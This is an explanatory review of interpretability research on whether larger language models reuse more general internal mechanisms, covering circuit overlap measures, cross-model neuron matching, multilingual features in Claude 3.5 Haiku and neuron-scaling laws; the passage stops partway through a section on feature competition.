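# Do larger and more capable AI models use more general internal mechanisms?

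## What counts as a general mechanism, and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its makers choose the training procedure, which sets billions of numerical parameters, but nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to add two numbers or finish a rhyme. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover such methods from the network's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses *mechanism* to mean the arrangement of internal activity and transformations that produces a particular behaviour.

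Researchers have not settled whether these mechanisms become more general as models grow. A larger model might use the same internal parts for many tasks, or it might add more parts that each specialise in one narrow subject. Some researchers think larger models share more parts across tasks, some think the shared parts make up a smaller fraction of larger models, and others think design and training matter more than size.

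The debate goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about networks that classify images. *Zoom In* made three claims, which it described as speculative. The third, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", became known as the universality hypothesis. The evidence, which the essay described as anecdotal, was that detectors for curves, and for places where fine texture meets coarse texture, had turned up in four image networks of different design. In the essay, "tasks" meant the different jobs for which people had trained separate image networks. A language model does thousands of jobs with one set of parameters, so "tasks" has since also come to mean the different jobs a single model does, and the double meaning causes a good deal of confusion.

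The answer matters because explaining part of a model takes a lot of work. If one part serves fifty behaviours, a single explanation of it helps with all fifty, and if the same part turns up in every model, the explanation also applies to future models. Olah and colleagues imagined that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could build a "periodic table" of visual features. In the opposite case, they thought, researchers would have to pick a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) argued in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that if low-level circuits differ completely between models, it makes little sense to spend months of manual labour on one of them, and funding should go to automated methods instead.

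### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description of this design on which most later work relies. For every token the model keeps a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It starts as a code for the token itself. Each layer then computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so that at any depth

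residual stream = token code + everything the earlier layers have added.

Because the contributions simply add up, a late layer can pick up directly what a very early layer put there.

Two kinds of components add to the residual stream. An *attention head* takes information from one token's stream and adds it to another's. An *MLP block* (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. It expands the token's list of numbers into a longer one, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the *neurons*.

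Here, *component* means an attention head or a whole MLP block, which are the coarse units of a transformer. Neurons are much finer units. The models of two to four billion parameters analyzed in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) contain 234 to 1,188 components, but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. Two tasks can easily share most of their components and almost none of their neurons.

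### Features, superposition and circuits

A *feature* is a direction or unit in a model's activations that represents a recognisable property, such as "this text is French" or "the next word should rhyme with *cat*". The simplest arrangement would be one neuron per feature. Some neurons come close to this, and researchers call them monosemantic. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features. Olah and colleagues describe one in an image network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

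The usual explanation is *superposition*, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines as the idea that a layer of dimension n may represent many more than n features. For example, two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along each of the others. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers the right answer. When two features are active at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only for features that seldom occur together. Olah and colleagues found an image network that detected cars with one neuron and then, in the next layer, spread the car feature over neurons that mainly detected dogs. They suggested that the network could do this because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

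*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, and its predictions agree with the polysemantic neurons that people find in real networks. Barez and colleagues still call superposition in large language models a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise in a network that has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

To pull overlapping features apart, researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, on the activations of the first. It rewrites an activation vector x as a weighted sum,

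x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F,

where each d is a fixed direction and each f, which is never negative, gives the strength of that feature in this particular x. The list of directions is the *dictionary*. Training penalises the squared error of the reconstruction and, at the same time, the total of the strengths, so that for any one input nearly all of the f's are zero. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, rewrote vectors of 768 numbers with dictionaries of 24,576 features. They chose that length themselves, as everyone who trains a sparse autoencoder must. The length of a dictionary is therefore a setting of the tool, and nobody should mistake it for a count of the features in the model.

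A *circuit* is a small set of connected parts that causes a particular behaviour. Its nodes may be components, neurons or features, and its edges are the routes by which one node's output reaches another. The standard example is a pair of attention heads that continues a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" now occurs again, the heads raise the probability of "B". To find circuits, researchers run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one that calls for a different answer, swap activations between the two runs, and note which swaps change the output. Testing one part at a time is too slow when there are hundreds of thousands of neurons, so most large studies estimate the effect of each swap from gradients.

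Researchers check the result of such a search by *ablation*, which means switching a part off by setting its output to zero or to a neutral value such as its average. If accuracy collapses, the part was necessary for the task. Barez and colleagues distinguish necessity from sufficiency (the circuit performs the task with everything else neutralised) and from specificity (the intervention leaves other behaviours intact). A circuit can be necessary for a task even if ablating it badly disrupts other behaviours.

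### Three kinds of generality

"General" can mean at least three things in this literature. *Cross-task reuse* means that a model uses the same parts for several different tasks. *Context generality* means that the same feature or circuit represents one concept or performs one operation across languages, formats and subjects. *Universality* means that the same feature or circuit appears in separately trained models.

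A feature can be universal, in that it appears in every model studied, and still be narrow. For example, language models trained by three companies on different collections of text could all have a feature that responds only to chess moves in standard English notation, such as Nf3. The feature would not respond to the same move described in words or written in Spanish notation, as Cf3. Ablating it would impair the models' annotation of chess games but not their translation or arithmetic.

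Suppose that one of the three models also has a feature for "the larger of two quantities". The feature is active for prices in English, dates in Japanese and heights in a table, and the model depends on it for sorting lists, checking invoices and answering quiz questions. This feature has high reuse and context generality, but no universality, because the other two models handle prices, dates and heights with separate features.

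The chess feature is invented, but real models have similar ones. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that recurs across models and is active only in medical text. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) describes one that picks out JavaScript code. So finding that many features recur across models is not, by itself, evidence that the features are broad.

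Reuse also doesn't guarantee context generality, mostly because the unit being measured can be large. An MLP block with ten thousand neurons may contribute to arithmetic through one group of neurons and to French grammar through another. Both tasks then reuse the block without sharing a concept or operation. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) prefer finer units because large components play many unrelated roles. Li and Subramani add that a part may appear in every circuit just because every task needs it. One head that they found in all six of their task circuits attends mostly to the marker at the start of the prompt, whatever the prompt is about. Finding such a part explains little about how the model does any particular task.

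Universality comes in degrees. Barez and colleagues call it weak when models arrive at the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation but encode them differently, and strong when the internal representations themselves converge. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four kinds of similarity. Two networks that both sort lists correctly are similar in function, but they are similar in algorithm only if they go through the same steps. They may hold the same information without being similar in either of these ways. They are similar in implementation if individual neurons or heads do the same specialised jobs. Comparisons also vary in how different the models are. The easiest is between models that differ only in the random numbers used to start training. Wang and colleagues list harder ones, including comparisons across size, architecture, and language or medium. For the question of scale,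 a match between a small model and a large one is stronger evidence than a match between models that differ only in their random starting numbers.

### Measuring the overlap of two circuits

The most common measure of cross-task reuse is the *Jaccard overlap*, also called intersection over union, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If the circuit for addition has 20 components, the circuit for multiple-choice questions has 25, and they share 15, then there are 20 + 25 − 15 = 30 distinct components and the overlap is 15/30 = 0.5. The score ranges from 0 for circuits that share no components to 1 for identical circuits.

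Whether an overlap of 0.5 is high depends on the overlap expected by chance. In a model with 300 components, random sets of 20 and 25 would share about 20 × 25/300 ≈ 1.7 components, for a Jaccard overlap of roughly 0.04, so 0.5 is far above chance. But chance overlap rises steeply with circuit size. Two randomly chosen halves of a model would share about a quarter of its components and together include about three quarters, for an overlap of about 0.33.

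Model size can also distort the comparison. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) selects the top K of a model's N attention heads for each task, with K set to the square root of N, so two tasks would share about one head by chance in a model of any size. If two tasks share half of their top heads, they share 6 of 12 in a model with 144 heads, which is six times the chance figure, and 40 of 80 in a model with 6,400 heads, which is forty times the chance figure. The ratio to chance rises with model size even though the shared fraction stays at 0.5, which is why the paper also reports the shared fraction.

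Circuit searches are noisy, so two searches for the same task on different examples return somewhat different circuits. This limits how much overlap the method can find between tasks. To measure that limit, *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) splits the data for a single task in half and compares the two resulting circuits. If a task overlaps with itself at only 0.55, an overlap of 0.5 with another task is close to the limit, but if it overlaps with itself at 0.95, the same 0.5 indicates a real difference. The paper computes overlap separately for components and edges, since two tasks may use the same heads but connect them differently.

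### Testing whether the shared parts do shared work

Overlap measures only which components circuits share. To test whether that sharing affects performance, Li and Subramani ablate task B's circuit and measure the harm to performance on task A. Suppose the intact model scores 90 per cent on A. With A's own circuit ablated, it scores 30, a drop of 60 points. With the circuits of two other tasks ablated in turn, it scores 35 and 40, drops of 55 and 50. The *specificity gap* is the drop from ablating A's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the others, here 60 − 52.5 = 7.5 points. A gap near zero means that ablating another task's circuit harms performance on A about as much as ablating A's own. Had the other two drops been 4 and 6 points, the gap would have been 55, showing that A's circuit matters much more to A than the other circuits do.

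Removing any twenty components from a model does some damage, even if they are irrelevant to the task. Li and Subramani therefore also ablate a random set of the same size from outside the circuit, with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, and count only the damage from ablating the circuit that exceeds the damage from ablating the random set.

In the opposite test, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) runs the model on a prompt for task A, keeps normal activations only on the edges in B's circuit, and replaces the rest with activations from a corrupted prompt. The score, called cross-task faithfulness, measures how much of the model's behaviour on A survives. Even A's own circuit seldom recovers all of that behaviour, so the paper divides the score for B's circuit by the score for A's. If A's circuit recovers 0.8 of the behaviour and B's recovers 0.6, the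 normalised score is 0.75. This test can detect sharing even when Jaccard overlap is low, because a few shared edges may produce most of the behaviour.

Neither test shows whether A and B use the shared parts in the same way. A house's mains supply would pass the ablation test because cutting it stops every appliance, even though the appliances use the power differently. Evidence of a common operation has to come from examining what the shared parts compute, or from studying finer units.

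### Matching neurons between models

Universality must be measured differently, because neuron 512 in one model doesn't generally correspond to neuron 512 in another. Researchers usually run the same text through both models, record every neuron's activation at every token, and compute the Pearson correlation between each neuron in one model and each neuron in the other. A correlation of 1 means that the two neurons' activations rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

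Researchers then need a rule for what counts as a match. Dravid and colleagues accept a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match. If neuron u in the first model correlates most strongly with v in the second, but v correlates more strongly with some other neuron w, the pair does not count. They call the neurons that pass this test *Rosetta neurons*. Gurnee and colleagues use a threshold instead. With about a hundred thousand candidates, any neuron's best correlation will be fairly high by chance, so they subtract the best correlation found after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other model. They call a neuron universal if the difference is more than 0.5. The two rules test for slightly different things, so their counts are not comparable.

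Some model designs have no neurons that correspond to a transformer's, so Wang and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on each model and correlate the dictionary features instead. This adds another source of disagreement, because two autoencoders trained on the same model do not learn identical dictionaries. They use the match between two such autoencoders as an upper reference point.

Correlating neurons between models can produce false matches and miss real ones. Olah and colleagues warned that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would correlate strongly, because the pictures that activate one tend to activate the other, even though they are different features. Correlation will also miss a feature that two models share if each spreads it over a different set of neurons, because no single pair will match. Two models with few matched neurons may therefore still share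 a great deal of structure at the level of directions or circuits.

### Why the count can rise while the fraction falls

Suppose the number of neurons two models share follows a power law, R = c·xᵅ, where x is the number of neurons in each model and α is between 0 and 1. If α = 0.6, which is within the range that Dravid and colleagues fitted, and two models of 40,000 neurons share 2,000 (5 per cent), then two models fifty times as large, with 2 million neurons each, share 50^0.6 ≈ 10.5 times as many, or about 20,900 (1 per cent). A researcher would therefore report a tenfold increase if they counted the shared neurons, but a fall of about four fifths if they calculated the percentage shared.

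The same thing can happen with circuits inside one model. Two circuits of 20 parts each that share 10 parts have an overlap of 10/30 = 0.33. Two circuits of 100 parts each that share 30 have an overlap of only 30/170 = 0.18, even though the number of shared parts has tripled.

The better number to use depends on the purpose. For a catalogue of features that will be useful in many models, the count matters, and an increase is good. For a complete account of one large model, the remainder matters more, and in the example it grows from 38,000 neurons to nearly 2 million. Neither number measures importance: 1 per cent of the neurons might have much more than 1 per cent of the effect on the model's output, and only ablation can show whether they do.

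### Scale is not capability

*Scale* is the size of a model, in parameters or neurons, or the amount of computation used to train it. *Capability* is how well the model performs. The two usually rise together, but capability can rise while size stays fixed. Dravid and colleagues took a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, which had been trained on little program code, and trained it further on JavaScript. Its perplexity on JavaScript, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell from 6.73 to 3.01. The model became much better at JavaScript with the same number of parameters, although the further training slightly increased its scale as measured by computation.

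Comparing a small model with a large one shows the effect of size only if everything else about the models and their training is the same. The Pythia models, a family built for research, come close to meeting this condition because they differ in size but were all trained on the same mixture of text and the same number of tokens. Commercial models from successive years differ in size, data, design and training method, so if a later model shares more of its internal mechanisms between tasks, any of these four differences could be responsible.

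## The view that larger models build more general mechanisms

The main evidence that larger models use more general mechanisms comes from a comparison of two models that differ in both size and training. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, and found features that do the same job in several languages or subjects. Features shared across languages were more prevalent in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model, which suggested to them that general representations are linked to capability.

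Their method, which Ameisen and colleagues developed, replaces the model's MLP blocks with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates a computation instead of reconstructing activations. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict what the MLP blocks at that layer and all later layers will add. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers can then draw an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are mostly active features and whose edges show how strongly each feature raises or lowers later features and the final answer. They prune the graph to its most influential nodes, group features with related meanings by hand, and check the resulting account by changing those features in Haiku itself.

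Lindsey and colleagues could satisfactorily explain how Haiku handled about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are all from that quarter. These cases show that Haiku has some general mechanisms, but not how common they are.

### One circuit in three languages

In one case study, Haiku completes the sentence *The opposite of "small" is* in English, French and Chinese. Lindsey and colleagues found that it uses mostly the same mechanism in all three languages. In the early layers, features at the word for "small" represent the operand, smallness. In the middle layers, another group of features at the end of the sentence represents the operation, finding the opposite. Together these activate features for largeness, which respond to many languages. In parallel, a third group identifies the language of the text, partly from the opening quotation mark, and selects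 the English, French or Chinese word.

The researchers then swapped each part separately.

- **Operation.** They took a group of synonym features from the English prompt *A synonym of "small" is* and put them in place of the features for opposites. Haiku then produced a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt, even when that was French or Chinese. The synonym features had to be about four times as strong as in their original prompt before the answer changed, and this threshold was much the same in all three languages.
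- **Operand.** They replaced the smallness features with heat features, again from an English prompt. Haiku answered with the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- **Language.** They replaced the early features that register one language with those for another. Haiku gave the same answer in the new language.

These swaps are stronger evidence than counting shared parts, because features from an English sentence would be unlikely to produce the right French and Chinese answers unless the model used them in the same way in all three languages.

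The sharing is only partial, though. The groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual contain 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to survive pruning in all three graphs. The second figure may understate the sharing a little, because it excludes any feature that falls just below the cutoff in one language. Still, reporting only the first figure makes the three circuits look more alike than they are.

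The shared features also favour English. The features for largeness have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages, which depend more on extra language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output. Their account of the circuit is also incomplete, because the step from "opposite" to "large" seems to work by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, and attribution graphs do not explain attention.

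### The translated-paragraph test

Lindsey and colleagues measured how common such features are by having Claude translate paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese, then recording which features were active anywhere in each version. For every paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they computed the Jaccard overlap between the features active in the two versions. They computed the same score for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. If a model used separate features for each language, translations would overlap no more than unrelated texts do.

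Overlap was low in the first and last layers, which deal with the words of a particular language, and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, especially for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, pairs that do not share a writing system. This supports the case for general features, because similar spelling cannot explain the overlap in those pairs. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reports that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features between languages as the smaller model does. The smaller model was presumably the 18-layer research transformer that Lindsey and colleagues mention in their acknowledgements as the other model they studied.

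In the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee reported that the overlap between translations rises with the length of the text. This could have been an artefact, since a longer text gives stray features more chances to become active in both versions. To check, they measured overlap separately for the first and last sentences of paired English and French paragraphs. The last sentences overlapped more, although they are no longer than first sentences on average. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Stray activity would not produce this pattern. Jermyn and Gurnee concluded that a model builds a richer representation of the meaning as it processes more text, and that both languages share this representation. Their result supports the test as a measure of shared meaning. It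 also means that the "more than twice" ratio applies to texts of a certain length and could differ for single sentences or whole chapters.

### One addition feature in many contexts

The second main example is arithmetic. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit. The second set includes a feature that works like one entry in a memorised addition table. It is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5.

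Lindsey and colleagues looked for other texts that activate this feature and found many with no written sum. One is a garbled table of astronomical measurements. Earlier observations lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one starts at minute 6 of the hour, so the next number should be 45. Another is a table of business costs that rise by about $9,000 a month, where $35,820 comes after $26,880.

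The strangest case is an academic citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. The feature was active where Haiku had to predict the year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers that both end in 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. So the same feature contributes to the answer in both a citation and a plain sum. Haiku can also use addition features for intermediate results. In a line of code that computes (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" by default, but they also contribute to the multiplication that gives 27.

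This is good evidence of context generality in one model, but the claim about scale has much weaker support. Lindsey and colleagues wrote that this reuse "appears to have emerged with model scale", but neither they nor Ameisen and colleagues report testing a smaller model's addition features on citations or tables. Ameisen and colleagues did compare the models on plain addition. The 18-layer model had similar but less precise families of features, and got 98.6 per cent of the sums right, against 100 per cent for Haiku. It also did much better when the prompt began with "calc:", a cue that Haiku did not need. This reliance on a cue would fit an addition circuit tied to a narrower range of contexts, but it was observed in the model's answers, not its internal mechanisms, and a smaller model may turn out to use its addition features in citations too.

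### Eyes in prose, code and typed drawings

Julius Tarng, Purvi Goel and Isaac Kauvar reported more examples of general features in the October 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. They studied pictures made from text, either as ASCII art, which arranges typed characters into a drawing, or as SVG, a code that describes shapes by their position, size and colour. In Haiku, they found a feature that was active for the eyes of an ASCII face, for the circles that form the eyes of an SVG face, and for descriptions of eyes in several languages.

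The feature depends on context. An @ sign activates it only after enough lines to suggest a drawing of a head, and an SVG circle activates it only after a larger circle that could be a face. Some of these features also influence what a model draws. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more advanced model, for an SVG picture in the style of a smiley face. Suppressing a feature associated with the word "smile" made the face frown, and strengthening one associated with "cat" added ears and whiskers.

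French prose and the coordinates of a circle differ more than any inputs compared in the translation test. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar found features that span such different inputs in models ranging from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5. This adds to the evidence that general features exist, but they did not measure whether the more advanced models have more of them. Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

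### Why a model might share mechanisms

The usual theoretical argument is that training should favour shared mechanisms when a model has many tasks and limited capacity, because sharing saves parameters. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* that learning one abstraction for many languages takes fewer parameters than learning the same grammatical feature separately for each. A model that handled plurals separately in twenty languages would need twenty plural features, whereas a model with one shared feature could use the saved capacity for something else.

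But a larger model has more capacity, which weakens the pressure to save it. If the number of neurons grows tenfold while the tasks stay the same, this argument implies less sharing. Larger models usually train on more text and learn more tasks, so capacity may remain scarce. Even then, if tasks and capacity grow at the same rate, the pressure stays constant, and supporters of the view need another explanation for why sharing would increase.

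One possible explanation is that sharing features makes learning from data more efficient. A plural feature shared by twenty languages is trained on text from all twenty, so a language with little text benefits from the others. This advantage remains when a model has more neurons. Brinkmann and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why models trained on more than 90 per cent English text do so well in other languages. They suggest that such models may first learn robust abstractions from English and then apply them to other languages, while a more balanced mixture could encourage separate abstractions for each language that never merge.

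The structure of language may be another cause. *The Same but Different*, a case study of English and Chinese models, found evidence that models use the same circuit for a grammatical process the two languages share, whether the models are multilingual or trained on only one language. A model trained only on Chinese saves no space by resembling an English model, so the need to save space cannot explain the similarity between monolingual models.

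Finally, a general routine may take several steps to compute. A model has to turn particular words into an abstract concept, do something with the concept, and turn the result back into words. Larger models usually have more layers in which to do this. This is the most direct of the three explanations for why sharing would grow with size, although it would stop applying once a model had enough layers.

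### Two models are not a trend

A comparison of two models cannot show whether a difference continues as size increases, and Haiku and the 18-layer model also differ in their training. Ameisen and colleagues note that the 18-layer model had only been through pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Haiku had also been through fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The two transcoders were trained on different data too, because the data for Haiku's transcoder also included fine-tuning text.

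Fine-tuning can produce general features by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found "harmful request" features in Haiku that combine many narrower features for particular kinds of harm and are active mainly in conversations with a user. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few features for refusing requests. The researchers think Haiku learned the separate kinds of harm in pretraining and fine-tuning then joined them. At least one of their general mechanisms therefore seems to come from a stage of training that the smaller model never went through. Differences in how much French and Chinese text each model was trained on could also affect the translation test.

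A small study on the forum LessWrong shows how easily a comparison of two models can mislead. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* compares GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) with Gemma 2 9B (9 billion) on texts that express the same content in different forms, such as symbols and prose. Among the 20 most active features for each text, overlap was 18.9 per cent in GPT-2 and 60.3 per cent in Gemma, about three times as high. But among "specialist" features, which respond selectively to one kind of text, the Jaccard overlap was only slightly higher in Gemma (0.181) than in GPT-2 (0.151).

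Much of the large gap may come from differences between the dictionaries. A typical text activated about 1 per cent of the features in GPT-2's dictionary and between 7 and 38 per cent of those in Gemma's. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.005 for two texts that each activate 1 per cent of a dictionary, and about 0.23 for two that each activate 38 per cent.

Anthropic's comparison is less exposed to this problem. In the largest transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues trained, the average token activated 88 of 10 million features in the 18-layer model and 235 of 30 million in Haiku, which are similar fractions. The baseline of unrelated paragraphs also gives some protection, because it measures how much overlap arises without any shared meaning. The difference between the two models is probably real, but its explanation is still unsettled.

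### Shared features in small models

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested whether general features appear only in large models by looking for them in small ones. Their test was more direct than Anthropic's because they trained the models themselves. The larger models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and the smaller ones had 4 layers and about 68 million. They trained all but one on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 per cent of the text. They trained the remaining model, which had 12 layers, on text with no English.

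They then gave every transcoder feature a multilingual score. For a feature f, let p_l be the share of its active text sequences that are in language l. The score is the entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value:

H(f) = −(Σ p_l log p_l) / log 5.

A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, about 0.43 if it is equally active in two, and 1 if it is equally active in all five. The researchers averaged these scores for each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often.

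With every mixture of languages, the score in the 12-layer models was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, as in Haiku. Even the model without English had this pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6, so the sharing in the middle layers does not depend on English. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters.

These results weaken any claim that general features need a large model, since 178 million parameters are very few by current standards. Sharing could still increase with size. Harrasse and colleagues measured how evenly features are active across languages, whereas Lindsey and colleagues measured overlap between translations, so their scores are not directly comparable.

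One finding does suggest a minimum size. In the 4-layer models, the score was about the same in every layer. Harrasse and colleagues take this as a sign that a rise in the middle layers requires a certain depth, which fits the idea that abstraction takes several steps. However, they trained the 4-layer models on simple children's stories and the 12-layer models on web text, so the difference in text may have contributed. The 4-layer models may also have had shared features that weren't concentrated in the middle layers. Harrasse and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to models with more than 10 billion parameters.

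Harrasse and colleagues also found that their models did better in English than in other languages, even after training on equal amounts of each. They attribute the gap mainly to weak features in the late layers and to the way text is split into tokens, which breaks many Arabic words into small fragments, and less to a lack of shared circuits. This complicates the link between sharing and capability, because a model can have general features and still perform poorly if it fails to convert words into those features or the features into answers.

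Brinkmann and colleagues compared two models with the same size, 8 billion parameters, but different training data. Llama 3 was trained mostly on English, while Aya 23 was built for 23 languages. For each grammatical concept, such as gender or tense, they found the 32 most influential features in each language and measured how many recurred between languages. Overlap reached 50 per cent and was mostly similar in the two models. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. For grammar, the balance of languages in training made little difference to overlap at this size, which is some evidence against data as the explanation for Haiku's lead. Testing the effect of scale would require the same measurement on models of different sizes, such as the Pythia family.

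### Whether measured sharing is a lower bound

Lindsey and colleagues argue that their figures understate how much Haiku generalises. A transcoder often splits one general concept into several narrow features, a problem called *feature splitting*. If Haiku has a single mechanism for largeness but the transcoder gives it one feature for English and another for Chinese, the overlap score counts the two features as different. For example, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. The features also became less general as the transcoder grew.

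This is a reasonable argument about a single model, but the bound isn't strict. A feature can be active in two texts but matter in only one, as the gap between 20 and 10 of the 27 multilingual features shows. Counting active features can therefore overstate how much mechanisms are shared.

The argument is less useful for comparing models, because their scores may be underestimated by different amounts. Haiku's largest transcoder has three times as many features as the 18-layer model's, so splitting should, if anything, have lowered Haiku's score more, and its true lead would be larger than the measured one. But Haiku is also a more complex model, and its transcoder left more of its activity unexplained, with a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent against 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model. If the missing features are mostly rare and narrow, Haiku would look more general than it is. Researchers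 cannot tell which error is larger without transcoders that describe both models equally well.

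## The view that shared structure is a shrinking part of larger models

The comparison between Haiku and the 18-layer model covers only two sizes. Dravid and colleagues measured shared structure in language models from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They found that larger models have more neurons that recur between separately trained models, but that these neurons make up a smaller share of the total. This is the main evidence for the view that shared structure is a smaller part of larger models. It concerns universality, or what separately trained models have in common, so it does not directly contradict the evidence that Haiku uses the same features in several languages.

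### Matching neurons across model families

Dravid and colleagues used pretrained models without fine-tuning from four families: Pythia, OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's OPT and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They compared models of similar size in 21 combinations of two or three, from Pythia-160M with the smallest GPT-2 up to OPT-30B with Qwen2.5-32B. For each pair of models, they ran both on 10 million tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code. They then looked for Rosetta neurons, which are pairs of neurons, one from each model, that are each other's best match. Before computing the correlations, they had to align the activations, because a word like "unbelievable" may be one token in one model and three in the other. They cut the text only where both models have a token boundary and averaged each neuron's activation within each piece.

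The best-match rule sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons could match merely because neither has a better partner. To see how often this happens, the researchers shuffled the text positions of one model before computing the correlations. Each neuron kept the same range of activations, but the two models' activations no longer lined up at the same places in the text. Only about 20 to 100 pairs matched, and the number did not grow steadily with model size. Untrained Pythia models of five sizes gave a similar result, with between 51 and 143 matches. The real counts are in the thousands, so chance explains very few of them.

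The strictness of the rule could also affect the count. If a larger model used several near-identical neurons for one feature, a rule that allows each neuron only one partner would miss most of those neurons. Dravid and colleagues repeated the count with looser rules that accept a pair if each neuron is among the other's several best matches. They found more pairs, but the count's growth with model size hardly changed.

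### The count rises and the fraction falls

In language models, the number of matches, R, fits the power law R = c·xᵅ, where x is the number of neurons and α is about 0.5 to 0.7. In the earlier example, where α was 0.6, a fiftyfold increase in neurons multiplied the number of matches by about 10 and reduced the fraction of neurons that matched to about a fifth of its original value. With α = 0.5, the number of matches would grow by a factor of about 7 and the fraction would fall to about a seventh of its original value. With α = 0.7, the number would grow by a factor of about 15 and the fraction would fall to nearly a third.

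Larger models in these families often differ from smaller ones in more than size, which was also the weakness of the Haiku comparison. Dravid and colleagues dealt with this by comparing pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their random starting numbers. All five sizes were trained with the same recipe on the same 300 billion tokens.

| Pythia model (parameters) | Neurons | Matched neurons | Fraction matched |
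|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of neurons grows 32-fold and the number of matches grows 10-fold, which fits an exponent of 0.68. The fraction of neurons with matches therefore falls as models get larger, but this pattern develops during training. After 2 billion tokens, the exponent was 1.11, so larger models had proportionally more matches than small ones. The exponent barely changed after the first 50 billion tokens.

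This isolates the effect of size much better than the comparison between Haiku and the 18-layer model. But 410 million parameters is small, and the evidence for larger models comes from comparing different model families, which differ in training as well as size.

Vision models of up to 5 billion parameters mostly follow the same kind of law. An exception is DINOv3, an image model from Meta whose matches do not rise steadily with size. Its training adds a constraint that keeps its intermediate representations close to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how the network arranges features among neurons. If so, the law depends on training as well as size.

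### A model of features competing for neurons

Dravid and colleagues explain the law with a mathematical model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The network represents more features than it has neurons. Rank the features by importance, and let the feature of rank r have importance

w_r = C·r^(−β), with β greater than 1.

If β is 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.

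Each feature also has an *isolation score*, s_r. For the neuron most devoted to the feature, this is the variance that comes from the feature divided by the variance that comes from everything else. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance. A score near 0 means that the feature accounts for little of any single neuron's variance, although the network may still represent the feature across many neurons.

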